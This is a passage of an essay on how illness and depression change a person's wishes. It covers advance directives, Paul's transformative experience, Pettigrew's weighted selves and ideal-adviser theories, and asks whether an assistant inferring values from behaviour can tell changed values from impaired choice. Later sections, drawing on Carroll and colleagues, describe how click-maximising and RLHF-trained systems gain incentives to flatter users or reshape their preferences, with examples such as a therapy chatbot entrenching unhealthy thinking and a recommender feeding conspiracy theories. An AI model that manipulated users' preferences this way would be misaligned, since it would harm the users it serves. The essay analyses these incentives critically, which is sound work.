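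The respondents chose to take part and reported their own diagnoses, so the 82% figure may not hold for everyone with bipolar disorder. But their testimony avoids two of Dresser's objections. Someone who has had four manic episodes knows what the fifth is likely to involve, and after each one she can withdraw the directive or improve it. She has also compared the two states herself and says which one she trusts, rather than asking a healthy stranger to judge her values.

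A directive still has to specify when it applies. "If I haven't slept for three nights and start giving away money" leaves less to argue about than "If I become manic", which requires a psychiatrist to decide whether a burst of energy is mania or a good month. Ana could similarly ask her sister to make her wait two weeks before resigning from anything during a bad spell. If she still wants to resign after that, she has lost only two weeks. A directive that forced her into rehabilitation would demand much more of her, and she would have much less experience to base it on because she has never been through the programme.

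### The self who will look back

Another defence of overriding someone's wishes is that she will be grateful afterwards. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed that a patient's eventual thanks could help to justify compulsory treatment. Stefan Priebe and colleagues later interviewed involuntary psychiatric patients in 11 European countries. A month after admission, between 39% and 71% of patients, depending on the country, thought that admitting them had been right. After three months the range was 46% to 86%. Many patients did approve of their admission afterwards, but in every country a substantial number didn't, and nobody could have assumed on the day of admission that a particular patient would.

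Gratitude has another weakness as a test: a person may be grateful whichever choice her family made. Ana might thank her family for pushing her into rehabilitation if she recovered, but she might also thank them for leaving her alone if she became a happy novelist.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why such choices are difficult. Some experiences teach you something you can't learn any other way, such as how an unfamiliar fruit tastes. Others change what you care about most. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both, and her examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. You can't make these choices by the ordinary method of multiplying values by probabilities, because you don't know what the new life would be like and so can't say how much it is worth to you. By the time you find out, you may be judging it by different standards. Paul suggests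 deciding instead whether you want to discover what that life is like and who you would become.

Havi Carel, Ian James Kidd and Richard Pettigrew applied this idea to illness in 2016. Serious illness can transform people in both ways, although they seldom choose it, and patients then have to decide on treatments whose results they can't imagine. This weakens the authority of Ana's remark at thirty-five, because she was rejecting a life she had never lived, on behalf of someone who would want different things.

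Pettigrew goes further in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) by proposing a way to choose. He treats a person's past, present and future selves like members of a group making a joint decision. Each self gives every outcome a value, or utility. The person takes a weighted average of these utilities for each outcome and chooses the option whose expected average is highest, using the probabilities she accepts now.

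Suppose Ana's employer offers her enough money to write for three years if she leaves by Friday. Assume she knows how each choice would turn out. The past Ana loved the job, but the present Ana can hardly bear it. The future Ana's score for each choice comes from the woman that choice would produce, a settled insurance manager if she stays or a settled writer if she leaves.

| | Keep the job | Take the money |
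|---|---|---|
| Past Ana | 9 | 2 |
| Present Ana | 2 | 7 |
| Future Ana | 6 | 7 |
| Average, equal weights | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Average, weights of 20%, 50% and 30% | 4.6 | 6.0 |

With equal weights Ana should stay, and if the present counts for half she should go. In general, keeping the job wins only when

7 × (past weight) > 5 × (present weight) + 1 × (future weight).

If the past counts for nothing, she should always take the money. Pettigrew doesn't prescribe one set of weights for everyone. This may be right for someone deciding for herself, because sensible people can differ in how loyal they feel to what they used to want. But it makes the method risky when someone else chooses the weights. Ana's sister, who misses running with her, could give the past a weight of 50% without noticing that she had made the decision for Ana.

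The present Ana's state of mind also affects the result in ways that the weights don't control. Real choices involve probabilities, which come from her current beliefs. If depression has convinced her that she can't recover, a recovered future self adds nothing to the sum, however much weight she gives to the future. A depressed person may also rate everything between 0 and 3, and her preferences would then count for less than the table suggests, merely because she uses small numbers.

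### When two present selves take turns

Pettigrew's method assumes that Ana can say roughly who her future selves will be, but some illnesses come and go too unpredictably for that. *Uncertain Abilities, Diachronic Agency, and Future Selves* introduces Diego, who has chronic pain and is choosing a career. Between flares he wants to be a park ranger. During a flare that work would be too hard on his body, and his values also change. He finds it so hard to describe his pain to others that he becomes interested in how people could do it better, and he wants to research that instead. Diego can't predict which state he will be in more often.

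During a flare, Diego would choose research even if the ranger job were somehow open to him, so research isn't a fallback he wants only because he can't be a ranger. The explanation is that people often value doing something themselves, and may value it only while they can do it. Alex, another character in the paper, loved running marathons but stopped caring about them after an illness left her too tired to run, and she had no wish to volunteer at races instead. Because Diego's abilities come and go, what he values changes with them.

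Both sets of Diego's wishes are reasonable and both are his, so a helper shouldn't try to decide which is the real Diego. The paper compares someone in his position to a couple with job offers on opposite coasts. A mediator would look for a plan that each of them could accept, without trying to make either want what the other wants. The paper applies this to Jo, who has nerve pain and wants to be a political correspondent between flares and a disability advocate during them. Her overarching plan is to have a fulfilling career, which for now requires keeping both routes open. She could volunteer for a charity at weekends when she is well, and she shouldn't turn down an easy chance to meet a local politician when she is in pain.

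This advice is sensible for helpers too. If Diego asks a friend during a flare to withdraw his application to train as a ranger, the friend could point out that he can't reapply for a year, and that his research application isn't due until spring. But Diego can't keep both routes open indefinitely. Doing so takes money and energy, which ill people often lack, and if he never chooses, he will end up with neither career.

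Mediation also depends on both perspectives being reasonable. The paper allows a mediator to disregard a party with unreasonable preferences, and accepts that severe enough pain or fatigue can stop a person from valuing much. If Ana loves her friends on good days and thinks on bad ones that she has never mattered to anybody, it would be a mistake to compromise by cancelling half the visits. On her bad days she seems only to lose sight of things, whereas Diego's flares make him see something worth doing.

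### The self she would be if well and informed

Each of Ana's actual selves may be ignorant or unwell, so some philosophers appeal to an idealised version of her who is neither. Their theories are called ideal-adviser theories. According to Peter Railton, what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead.

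The informed self advises the actual person, so she recommends what suits Ana's real circumstances rather than simply what she would want for herself. An ideal Ana with a perfect back might long to go running, but she would know that the actual Ana can't, and would recommend something else. She would also know how likely rehabilitation is to help and how Ana would feel about the programme afterwards. She therefore seems an excellent person to consult about a refusal based on the belief that "nothing will help".

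The main objection is that the better-informed adviser may not sympathize with Ana. David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that a version of a person with vastly more knowledge and experience might see her actual self much as many people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. An adviser who remembers every pleasure of a healthy body might find Ana's small successes pitiful, such as the good paragraph she has just finished, even though Ana herself does not.

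One could require the adviser to care about Ana and to know how well people adapt. But knowing this as a fact may not be enough. The former colostomy patients discussed earlier had lived with the condition, yet they valued that life about as poorly as people who never had. Connie Rosati and others have doubted that one person could vividly grasp all the lives open to her, because some can be appreciated only from a particular outlook, and taking up one outlook may mean losing another. Requiring the adviser to care about Ana is also a problem, because caring about her means wanting what is good for her, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

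Most of the trouble comes from imagining an adviser who is well in every respect. Ana's bad back limits what she can do, while her depression may limit what she can imagine. The adviser should be free of the depression, because it may distort the advice, but there is no similar reason to cure her back. An adviser who still has the pain will know what a morning with it is like and is less likely to despise a life built around it.

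Nobody can interview this woman, but Ana comes close to being her in a week when her mood lifts and her back still hurts. So do people who have had chronic pain for years and were once as hopeless as Ana is. They can tell her whether their earlier views about rehabilitation were right, but not how much she should care about walking without pain.

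## Can a machine tell a changed value from a damaged ability to choose?

Ana's assistant has two years of her emails and calendar entries, including every invitation she accepted and every appointment she cancelled. One common method for learning a person's values from such records is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers give a system a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number, and the system learns to act in ways that score well. The inverse method starts with someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

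The method can work very well. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But a driver usually knows where the other roads lead and could have taken them, whereas Ana may be turning down rehabilitation because she is wrong about what it would lead to or is too worn out to go.

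### Three explanations for one refusal

To get from choices to values, a system has to assume some link between them. A common assumption is that people choose better options more often, though not every time. For an offer that someone can accept or refuse, this gives

P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)), where d = pV − c.

Here p is the person's estimate of her chance of success, V is how much she values success, and c is how much she minds the effort. The difference d measures how much better accepting is than refusing. She accepts half the time if d is 0 and 95% of the time if d is 3.

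Suppose rehabilitation has a 50% chance of working (a rounder figure than the 40% used so far), recovery is worth 10 to Ana and the effort costs her 2. Then d is 3 and she should nearly always accept. In fact, her doctors offer her one place after another and she accepts about 18% of them, which corresponds to a d of −1.5. At least three explanations fit:

| | V | p | c | Accepts as offered | If success is guaranteed | If the effort is halved |
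|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She no longer values recovery | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 18% | 27% | 38% |
| She is hopeless | 10 | 0.05 | 2 | 18% | Nearly 100% | 38% |
| Effort has become costly | 10 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 18% | 97% | 85% |

A system that saw only Ana's refusals couldn't tell which of these explanations was right, however many it saw. But the help she needs depends on the explanation. If she no longer values recovery, her doctors should probably stop pressing her and ask what she does want. If she is hopeless, they could treat her depression and introduce her to people who once felt the same and got better. If the effort has become too much for her, she needs shorter sessions, better pain relief and a lift to the clinic. Leaflets about success rates wouldn't help in that case, because she already believes the rates.

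Some experimental evidence supports matching the help to the cause. In *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms*, Norbury, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had volunteers play an online game in which they pressed a button rapidly to win coins. Some learned to set themselves realistic goals, an exercise taken from therapy for low mood. Afterwards, they were less put off by effort than before, and the result held up in a second sample. Another exercise, questioning one's explanations for events, made people less likely to blame themselves when things went wrong. Each exercise affected only its own target. But most of the volunteers were not clinically depressed, and neither exercise was designed to change how likely they thought they were to succeed.

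### Changing the offer

The last two columns of the table show how two changes, taken together, would distinguish the explanations. Guaranteeing success would barely affect Ana's choice if she no longer cared about recovery, but would persuade her if she were hopeless or put off by the effort. Halving the effort, with the same chance of success, would make the biggest difference if effort were the obstacle.

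The guarantee would have to be hypothetical, though, and Ana would have to believe in it. Suppose she is so hopeless that, when told to imagine certain success, she can only believe in a 10% chance. Then d is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and she accepts 27% of the time, the same rate as if she no longer valued recovery.

The formula fails completely for someone who, as Ratcliffe describes, can't contemplate recovery at all. Her sum includes only the burden of the effort, so d is −2, and a guarantee doesn't change it. Someone who valued recovery at zero would make the same choices, so the formula can't distinguish the person whose ability to choose is most damaged from the person whose values have changed most.

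A better test would offer Ana some of what recovery would bring without asking her to believe in recovery. If she is delighted with a mobility scooter that gets her to the park this afternoon, she still cares about getting around. If she leaves it in the hall, she may not care, or she may be ashamed to be seen on it.

### What experiments on depressed people have found

Psychologists who fit models like this to patients' choices have attributed those choices to changes in almost every part of the formula. According to the review *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, Treadway and colleagues found that depressed patients responded less to the size of a reward and the chance of winning it, while Berwian and colleagues found that effort deterred patients more. But *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort* found no significant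 difference between depressed and other participants in how strongly effort deterred them.

The general reluctance that Valton and colleagues found in their apple-picking experiment would also fit Ana's refusals. If it lowered d by 4.5 and nothing else had changed, d would be 5 − 2 − 4.5 = −1.5, and she would again accept 18% of the time. She would accept 97% of the time with a guarantee and 38% with half the effort, which is almost the same pattern that hopelessness would produce. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to look at her other choices. Hopelessness about her back shouldn't stop her from walking to the shop for a cake, but a general reluctance might.

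The apple experiment guaranteed the apples to anyone who squeezed hard enough, so that doubts about the odds would not affect people's choices. But Valton and colleagues suggest that depressed people may have been less confident that they could squeeze hard enough, although participants succeeded more than 80% of the time even at the hardest level. If so, the general reluctance is partly due to a low p, the person's own estimate of the chance of success.

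A recent simulation of depression shows that two different causes can produce nearly the same behaviour. Stolicyn, Romaniuk and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression*, modelled a memory task in which people study a pattern and then pick it out from similar ones. Their simulated participants decided how much of the pattern to memorise by weighing the value of a right answer against the effort. Healthy participants were right 90% of the time. The researchers simulated depression either by cutting the value of a right answer by 79% or by cutting participants' belief that effort helps by 40%. Accuracy fell to 79% in both cases, and participants improved about equally little after a mistake. Only the simulated brain response to feedback differed, falling more when the value of a right answer was cut. Nobody has yet fitted this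 model to individual patients, and studies of the real brain signal in depression have produced inconsistent results.

Changing how much control people have may be more practical than measuring brain signals. In *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability*, participants did mental work for rewards, and in some rounds they lost control over the outcome. When rewards were plentiful, people with few depressive symptoms kept trying after they lost control, while those with more symptoms became less willing to make the effort. Ana's doctors could similarly let her choose the exercises and the pace, and see whether that makes her more willing to come.

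### Building human mistakes into the model

The simple formula treats every departure from the best choice as random, but real mistakes are often systematic, so the formula can badly mislead a system that relies on it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A system could predict perfectly when she will smoke next and still be wrong about what she values.

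Their solution was to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. They programmed simulated people who might have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open, and who might give too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone with this bias prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Given a few observed choices, the program calculates the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases.

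In one test, someone goes out to eat three times, choosing a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. One of the doughnut trips began as a walk towards the café, and on the café trip he took a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop. The program gave a 59% probability that he prefers the café, even though he chose doughnuts more often, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed.

Suppose that every week Ana books a session for the following Thursday, then cancels it on Thursday morning. A system that counted only her cancellations would infer that she doesn't want to go. A program like this one would also allow for the possibility that she does want to go but finds staying in bed too tempting when the morning comes. It could also treat hopelessness as a false belief, much like wrongly thinking that a restaurant has closed.

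It can only find the mistakes that its programmers thought of, though, and nobody gave it an inability to imagine a restaurant. Evans and colleagues also checked their program against ordinary people's judgements, on the grounds that people are good at reading each other in familiar situations. That seems fair for doughnuts. For illness it would be a poor standard, since healthy people badly misjudge what life on dialysis is like. (Evans and colleagues themselves wanted alternatives to human judgement as a standard.)

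### Why more behaviour isn't enough

No amount of data on a person's behaviour is enough, by itself, for a system to learn both what she wants and how she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and includes her biases and limitations. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce those same actions from it.

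The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. All of these accounts of Ana predict every refusal she has ever made:

- She wants to recover, and depression prevents her from acting on it.
- She wants exactly what she does, and chooses perfectly.
- She wants nothing, and acts out of pure habit.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and fails every time.

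More observation doesn't help, because the proof holds even for an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behavior. "I want to get better" counts as evidence only if we assume that she tends to say what she wants.

When many explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and found that the absurd accounts are among the simplest. The account in which Ana always fails is barely longer than its opposite, because it only adds a minus sign to both her wants and her planner. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account is probably longer because it has to specify when each human bias operates and how strongly.

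A system could rule out the possibility that Ana wants the opposite of everything she does, as people do all the time, but it would have to rely on assumptions about human beings because her behaviour doesn't refute that account. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which can't come from observation alone. Ruling out the absurd accounts still doesn't settle whether Ana has stopped caring about recovery or can't imagine it, because both are believable.

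The tests in the table relied on assumptions of this kind. We could use a guarantee to tell lost value from hopelessness only because we had assumed that Ana multiplies value by probability and subtracts effort. The legal presumption of capacity is another such assumption, since it attributes Ana's refusals to her values even when another explanation might be more likely. A programmer who copied that presumption into a value-learning system should recognize that doing so is a moral choice.

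### Which assumptions help

Economists have worked on a related problem for decades. Even if people always choose what seems best to them, we can't infer both what they want and what they believe from their choices alone. Rawat and Rust explain several ways around this, each of which holds something fixed from the start.

An observer who already knows what someone wants can infer what they believe from what they choose. Professional tennis players want to win, so researchers could use where players serve to infer how likely the players think each serve is to succeed. Researchers could do the same for Ana only by assuming she still wants to recover, which is the point in dispute.

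Economists more often fix the beliefs by assuming that people know the true odds. This is convenient but, in Ana's case, dangerous. If she has lost hope, a system that sets p at the true 50% and c at 2 has to set V at 1 to explain her refusals. It would record that she no longer values recovery, even though she values it as much as ever. If it then used that figure to plan her weeks, it would stop mentioning treatment to her.

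Observers usually also have to assign a fixed value to one option, because choices reveal only the differences in value between options. The formula sets the value of staying at home to zero. But if home has become a refuge worth 4.5 to her, she will refuse just as often, and the general reluctance described above may only reflect how much she now values being at home.

Finally, an observer can watch the same person in two situations where her actions have sufficiently different consequences. If the observer knows what she believes about each situation, they may be able to infer what she wants. Offering Ana a guarantee is based on this idea. The method fails if the consequences change but her beliefs about them don't.

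Later work has described these limits more exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out, for several popular models of choice, how much stays uncertain about the reward function and which errors in the model do no harm. It concludes that nobody will realistically be able to eliminate the uncertainty or the model errors outside very narrow domains. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people value outcomes for others, has a more encouraging result and reports recovering the values behind choices in fine detail. These findings are compatible because a model of how people choose can be good enough for experimental games and still be wrong for someone whose illness affects how she chooses.

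People also get better at choosing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer what someone wants while she is still learning how to get it. The paper proves that some methods succeed if her choices improve in certain ways, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. The first months of an illness fit this description. Ana may overdo things on Monday and spend Tuesday in bed because she hasn't yet learned to pace herself, so a system should put less weight on her choices from those months. But people learn by trying things. If hopelessness keeps her from attending even one session, her choices may never improve, and the system will learn no more from the later months than from the early ones.

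### How much healthy people change

Before a system treats a change in Ana's answers as a symptom, it needs an estimate of how often people change their answers anyway. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. The researchers analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

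On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. People who considered more of the patients' features, or who took longer to answer, were also less consistent. So inconsistency can be a sign that someone finds a question difficult, which isn't a reason to discount their answer.

The choice formula also predicts some inconsistency. If Ana accepts 18% of offers and her answers are independent, two answers in a row will differ about 30% of the time, even if nothing about her has changed.

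The researchers also trained AI models to predict each person's choices. They grouped participants by whether their answers to repeated questions were stable and whether the apparent reasoning behind their choices was stable from session to session. The best-performing kind of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both respects than for the 147 who were stable in both. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse over time.

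Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired, a system should probably follow their earlier, more careful answers, but if they had worked out what mattered most to them, it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices which had happened, and they call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone. The participants were members of the public deciding about imaginary strangers over a few days, so the figures may not carry over to someone deciding about her own life over two years, but the ambiguity does. Ana used to consider the company, the food and the journey before accepting an invitation, and now she asks only whether she will have to sit for long. She may have learned what makes an evening bearable, or she may be too exhausted to think about the rest.

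The researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. Ratcliffe warns that reasons can mislead too, but on a day when Ana's mood is better, her assistant could show her a month of her cancellations and ask which ones she regrets. If she regrets cancelling the sessions but not the dinners, the system has learned something it could not have learned from the cancellations alone.

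## Which wishes should an AI serve when a person's wishes change?

Suppose Ana's assistant could infer from her behaviour exactly what she wanted at every moment and what she would want if she recovered. It would still need a way to choose which wishes to serve, because what she wants while depressed differs from what she would want after recovering.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of this problem. Engineers usually describe an AI system's task with a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function. In the paper's dynamic-reward model, the person has a different reward function for each state of mind she could be in, and the system's actions can change that state. Her state of mind includes moods and beliefs as well as values, because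 current methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate them. An episode of depression therefore changes Ana's reward function even if her values stay the same.

### A choice with two steps

Suppose Ana has told the assistant to stop mentioning treatment for her depression. If it complies, which in this example has the same effect as doing nothing, she will stay depressed. If it keeps encouraging her, she will start treatment and recover before the second step. Each step lasts a few months.

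| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, rated by depressed Ana | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Encouragement, rated by depressed Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Encouragement, rated by recovered Ana | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Depressed Ana rates the second step of encouragement at only 1, even though she would be well by then, because she is judging it by her current preferences and sees little value in it.

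If the assistant uses the preferences of Ana's initial self, it should comply, because complying scores 6 and encouragement scores 1. If it uses the preferences she has at each moment, encouragement scores higher, 7 to 6, because depressed Ana rates its first step 0 and recovered Ana rates its second step 7. If it uses the preferences of her final self, recovered Ana rates both steps in retrospect, and encouragement scores higher, 8 to 6.

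Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these three. Applied to Ana, they give these results:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The self she is at the start | Compliance, 6 to 1 |
| Real-time reward | The self she is at each moment | Encouragement, 7 to 6 |
| Final reward | The self she is at the end | Encouragement, 8 to 6 |
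| Natural shifts | The selves she would have been if the AI had done nothing | Compliance, 6 to 1 |
| Constrained real-time | The self she is at each moment, but the AI must not alter how her wishes develop | Compliance, because encouragement would alter them |
| Myopic | Her present self, looking one step ahead | Compliance, 3 to 0 |
| Privileged | One self that the designers consider correct | Depends on which self they choose |
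| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, each of whom must like the plan at least as much as inaction | Compliance, because depressed Ana prefers it |

Five of the eight objectives leave Ana depressed. The natural-shifts objective has an especially unfortunate result, because it would give the assistant the least reason to encourage treatment for the people who most needed it. If Ana's depression were going to lift by itself, her ratings after recovery would count, and they might favour treatment. If it were going to last, only her ratings while depressed would count.

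Under ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability"), each possible self can in effect veto any departure from inaction, but not inaction itself. So if depressed Ana vetoes treatment, she is left alone, and recovered Ana can't veto that. Carroll and colleagues recognise that inaction will often be the only plan that passes, and suggest that designers should then consider whether to build the system at all.

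Designers could instead privilege recovered Ana. She would choose encouragement as long as she gave compliance a total below 8, which seems likely. But privileging a self they trust can still lead to an unacceptable result. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. A system that privileged his ambitious self would keep him writing poems indefinitely. Similarly, if the designers privileged Ana as she was before her back trouble, the assistant might keep pressing her to run.

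### The same sums for a healthy person

Ben, from Ana's writing group, is healthy. If his assistant left him alone, he would rate the next two steps 3 and 3. The assistant could instead flatter him and give him undemanding entertainment until almost anything pleased him. Ben as he is now would rate the two steps under that plan 0 and 1, while the easily pleased Ben would rate them 1 and 7.

Ben's ratings are the same as Ana's, so any objective that counts only ratings must score both cases the same. Changing Ben scores 7 on real-time reward and 8 on final reward, while leaving him as he is scores 6 on both. Treating Ana scored higher than not treating her because it would raise her ratings, and her recovery was just one way of raising them. If the assistant could instead persuade her that a life in bed was all anyone should want, and she rated the two steps 2 and 8, persuasion would score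 10 on real-time reward, compared with 7 for treatment.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two examples. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if his AI system showed him some, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Diana is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her, but if it did, she would feel energetic and be glad of the nudges. In both cases, each step of inaction before any push scores 10, the first unwanted push scores −100, and each later push scores 100. Over three steps, pushing scores a total of 100 and leaving the person alone scores 30. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, but no formula that uses only these numbers can recommend both.

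The numbers leave out what matters, such as Ana's illness. Designers therefore have to decide what else to include, and they can't settle that by making the ratings more accurate.

As with Pettigrew's weighted averages, the result also depends on how each self uses the rating scale. If depressed Ana had rated the first step of encouragement −2, compliance would have won by 6 to 5. She might give a lower rating because she dreads treatment more, or because she knows it will make the assistant stop. Carroll and colleagues compare the second possibility to strategic voting.

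### How training can reward influence

Carroll and colleagues argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, common training methods already resemble these objectives, so a company can adopt something close to one of them without openly choosing it.

A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time is optimising something like real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. The system can get more clicks by finding what she likes or by changing her so that she clicks more.

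Many chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and engineers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. They can rate an answer higher because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves out awkward facts.

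Engineers could also learn a user's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them over long conversations, an approach that resembles initial reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the engineers learn his preferences. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Learning his preferences again later might not help, because the chatbot may have entrenched the patterns by then.

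Making the system plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem. In Ana's case, a system that maximised real-time ratings one step ahead would comply, by 3 to 0. Two steps ahead it would encourage her, by 7 to 6, and if the same ratings continued for a third step, by 14 to 9. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two reward functions and a one-way change from one to the other. If the person would give higher ratings on average after the change than she could without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change her. Planning less far ahead discourages slow help as well as slow manipulation. It can even encourage some bad influence, such as clickbait, which gets attention at first but later loses the user's trust.

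Helping Ana recover counts as influence in this model. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if her reward function develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. Ana becomes depressed if the system does nothing, so an assistant that let this happen would have no influence on her, and one that helped her recover would have a great deal. Carroll and colleagues don't treat influence as bad in itself, since people build tutors and therapy chatbots to influence their users. But a designer who tried to minimise influence, thinking this was the safe choice, would favour the assistant that left Ana depressed.

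### Changes a person can steer

Carroll and colleagues leave open which kinds of influence are legitimate, but cite Nora Ammann, who has proposed a partial answer. Ammann judges a change in values by how it came about rather than by the values that result. In one of her examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, but Daniel directed the change and could have stopped at any point. Ammann thinks this ability to steer a change is a large part of what makes the change legitimate. She also describes an intermediate case, Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender system keeps serving videos about it.

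Ana's turn to writing does well by this standard. She didn't choose her back pain, but she chose to try writing and could have given it up. The changes that depression caused do badly because she can't slow or redirect them, even though nobody is manipulating her. Ammann's standard can therefore be a reason to doubt a change that illness caused. Taken strictly, it is also a reason to doubt the changes that come with grief and much of growing up, which people don't steer either. Ammann presents the standard as a starting point that needs more work.

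Recovery can pass the test. Antidepressants act on Ana's brain without giving her reasons, but she is still steering if she agrees to take them and can stop. She would not be steering if the assistant wore her down with reminders until she gave in, even if she thanked it later. But depression may already have weakened her ability to steer, in which case her refusal isn't fully self-directed either. Treatment might restore that ability, which could be an argument for some pressure, but anyone who thought Ana would be freer once she agreed with them could make the same argument. Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes forbid changes people would have welcomed, because she thinks abandoning it risks much worse.

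The standard also concerns whether someone may change a person's wishes, which is a different question from whether to respect the wishes that result. Elsa got her love of jazz from a cult, but it would be cruel to take away her records for that reason. Likewise, Ana's wish for a quiet evening deserves respect even if she has it only because she is depressed.

### What Ana would want if she knew more

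In an older proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. The AI would then act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. Carroll and colleagues class this as a privileged objective. It resembles the ideal-adviser theories discussed earlier, but it covers everyone at once.

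Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A grants his request without helping him. Ana is in the same position if she refuses rehabilitation only because she thinks it has never worked for anyone. She would readily agree to it once she saw the figures. Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation.

Removing Ana's depression takes a longer extrapolation. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, though he says he is protecting people and believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky imagines reducing the hatred, predicts that Fred would then be horrified by his plan, and concludes that helping Fred doesn't include killing Steve. One could imagine reducing Ana's hopelessness in the same way, but Fred already rejects hatred as a reason to kill, whereas Ana may regard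 her hopelessness as realistic. Extrapolating from her present outlook might then provide no reason to remove it.

Yudkowsky acknowledges a similar problem. He writes that if an AI extrapolated the wishes of people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease individually, they might turn out not to want anyone to rescue them. He starts instead from the extrapolated wishes of humanity as a whole, which leaves room for other people to decide that someone should get help she wouldn't have asked for, though he doesn't say what they would decide. For Ana, the answer depends on whether the extrapolation starts from her mind as it is or as it would be without the illness, and the definition is unclear on this.

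If the extrapolated Ana wants treatment, helping her recover carries out her wishes, and the influence this has on her needs no separate justification. But this reasoning makes it very easy to claim her authority for something she is refusing. Yudkowsky warns that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because they predict badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligent AI needs different precautions, but an assistant that knows Ana mainly from her emails has the same reasons for restraint as a friend.

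He also suggests that distant extrapolations should count for more as warnings than as instructions, although he later treats this rule as something people might choose to adopt rather than part of the initial design. The rule would suit Ana's case well, because the likelihood that she would be horrified once recovered is a good reason to wait before sending a resignation letter, but a weaker reason to push her into a programme she has refused.

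### Limits on how far an AI may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably affect what people want. They would have a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five conditions:

- **Inner coherence:** the system must not create too much conflict among the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
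- **Reflective endorsement:** the person she has become by the end must not strongly regret what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** the system may shift her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it must not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and it may help to correct them.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

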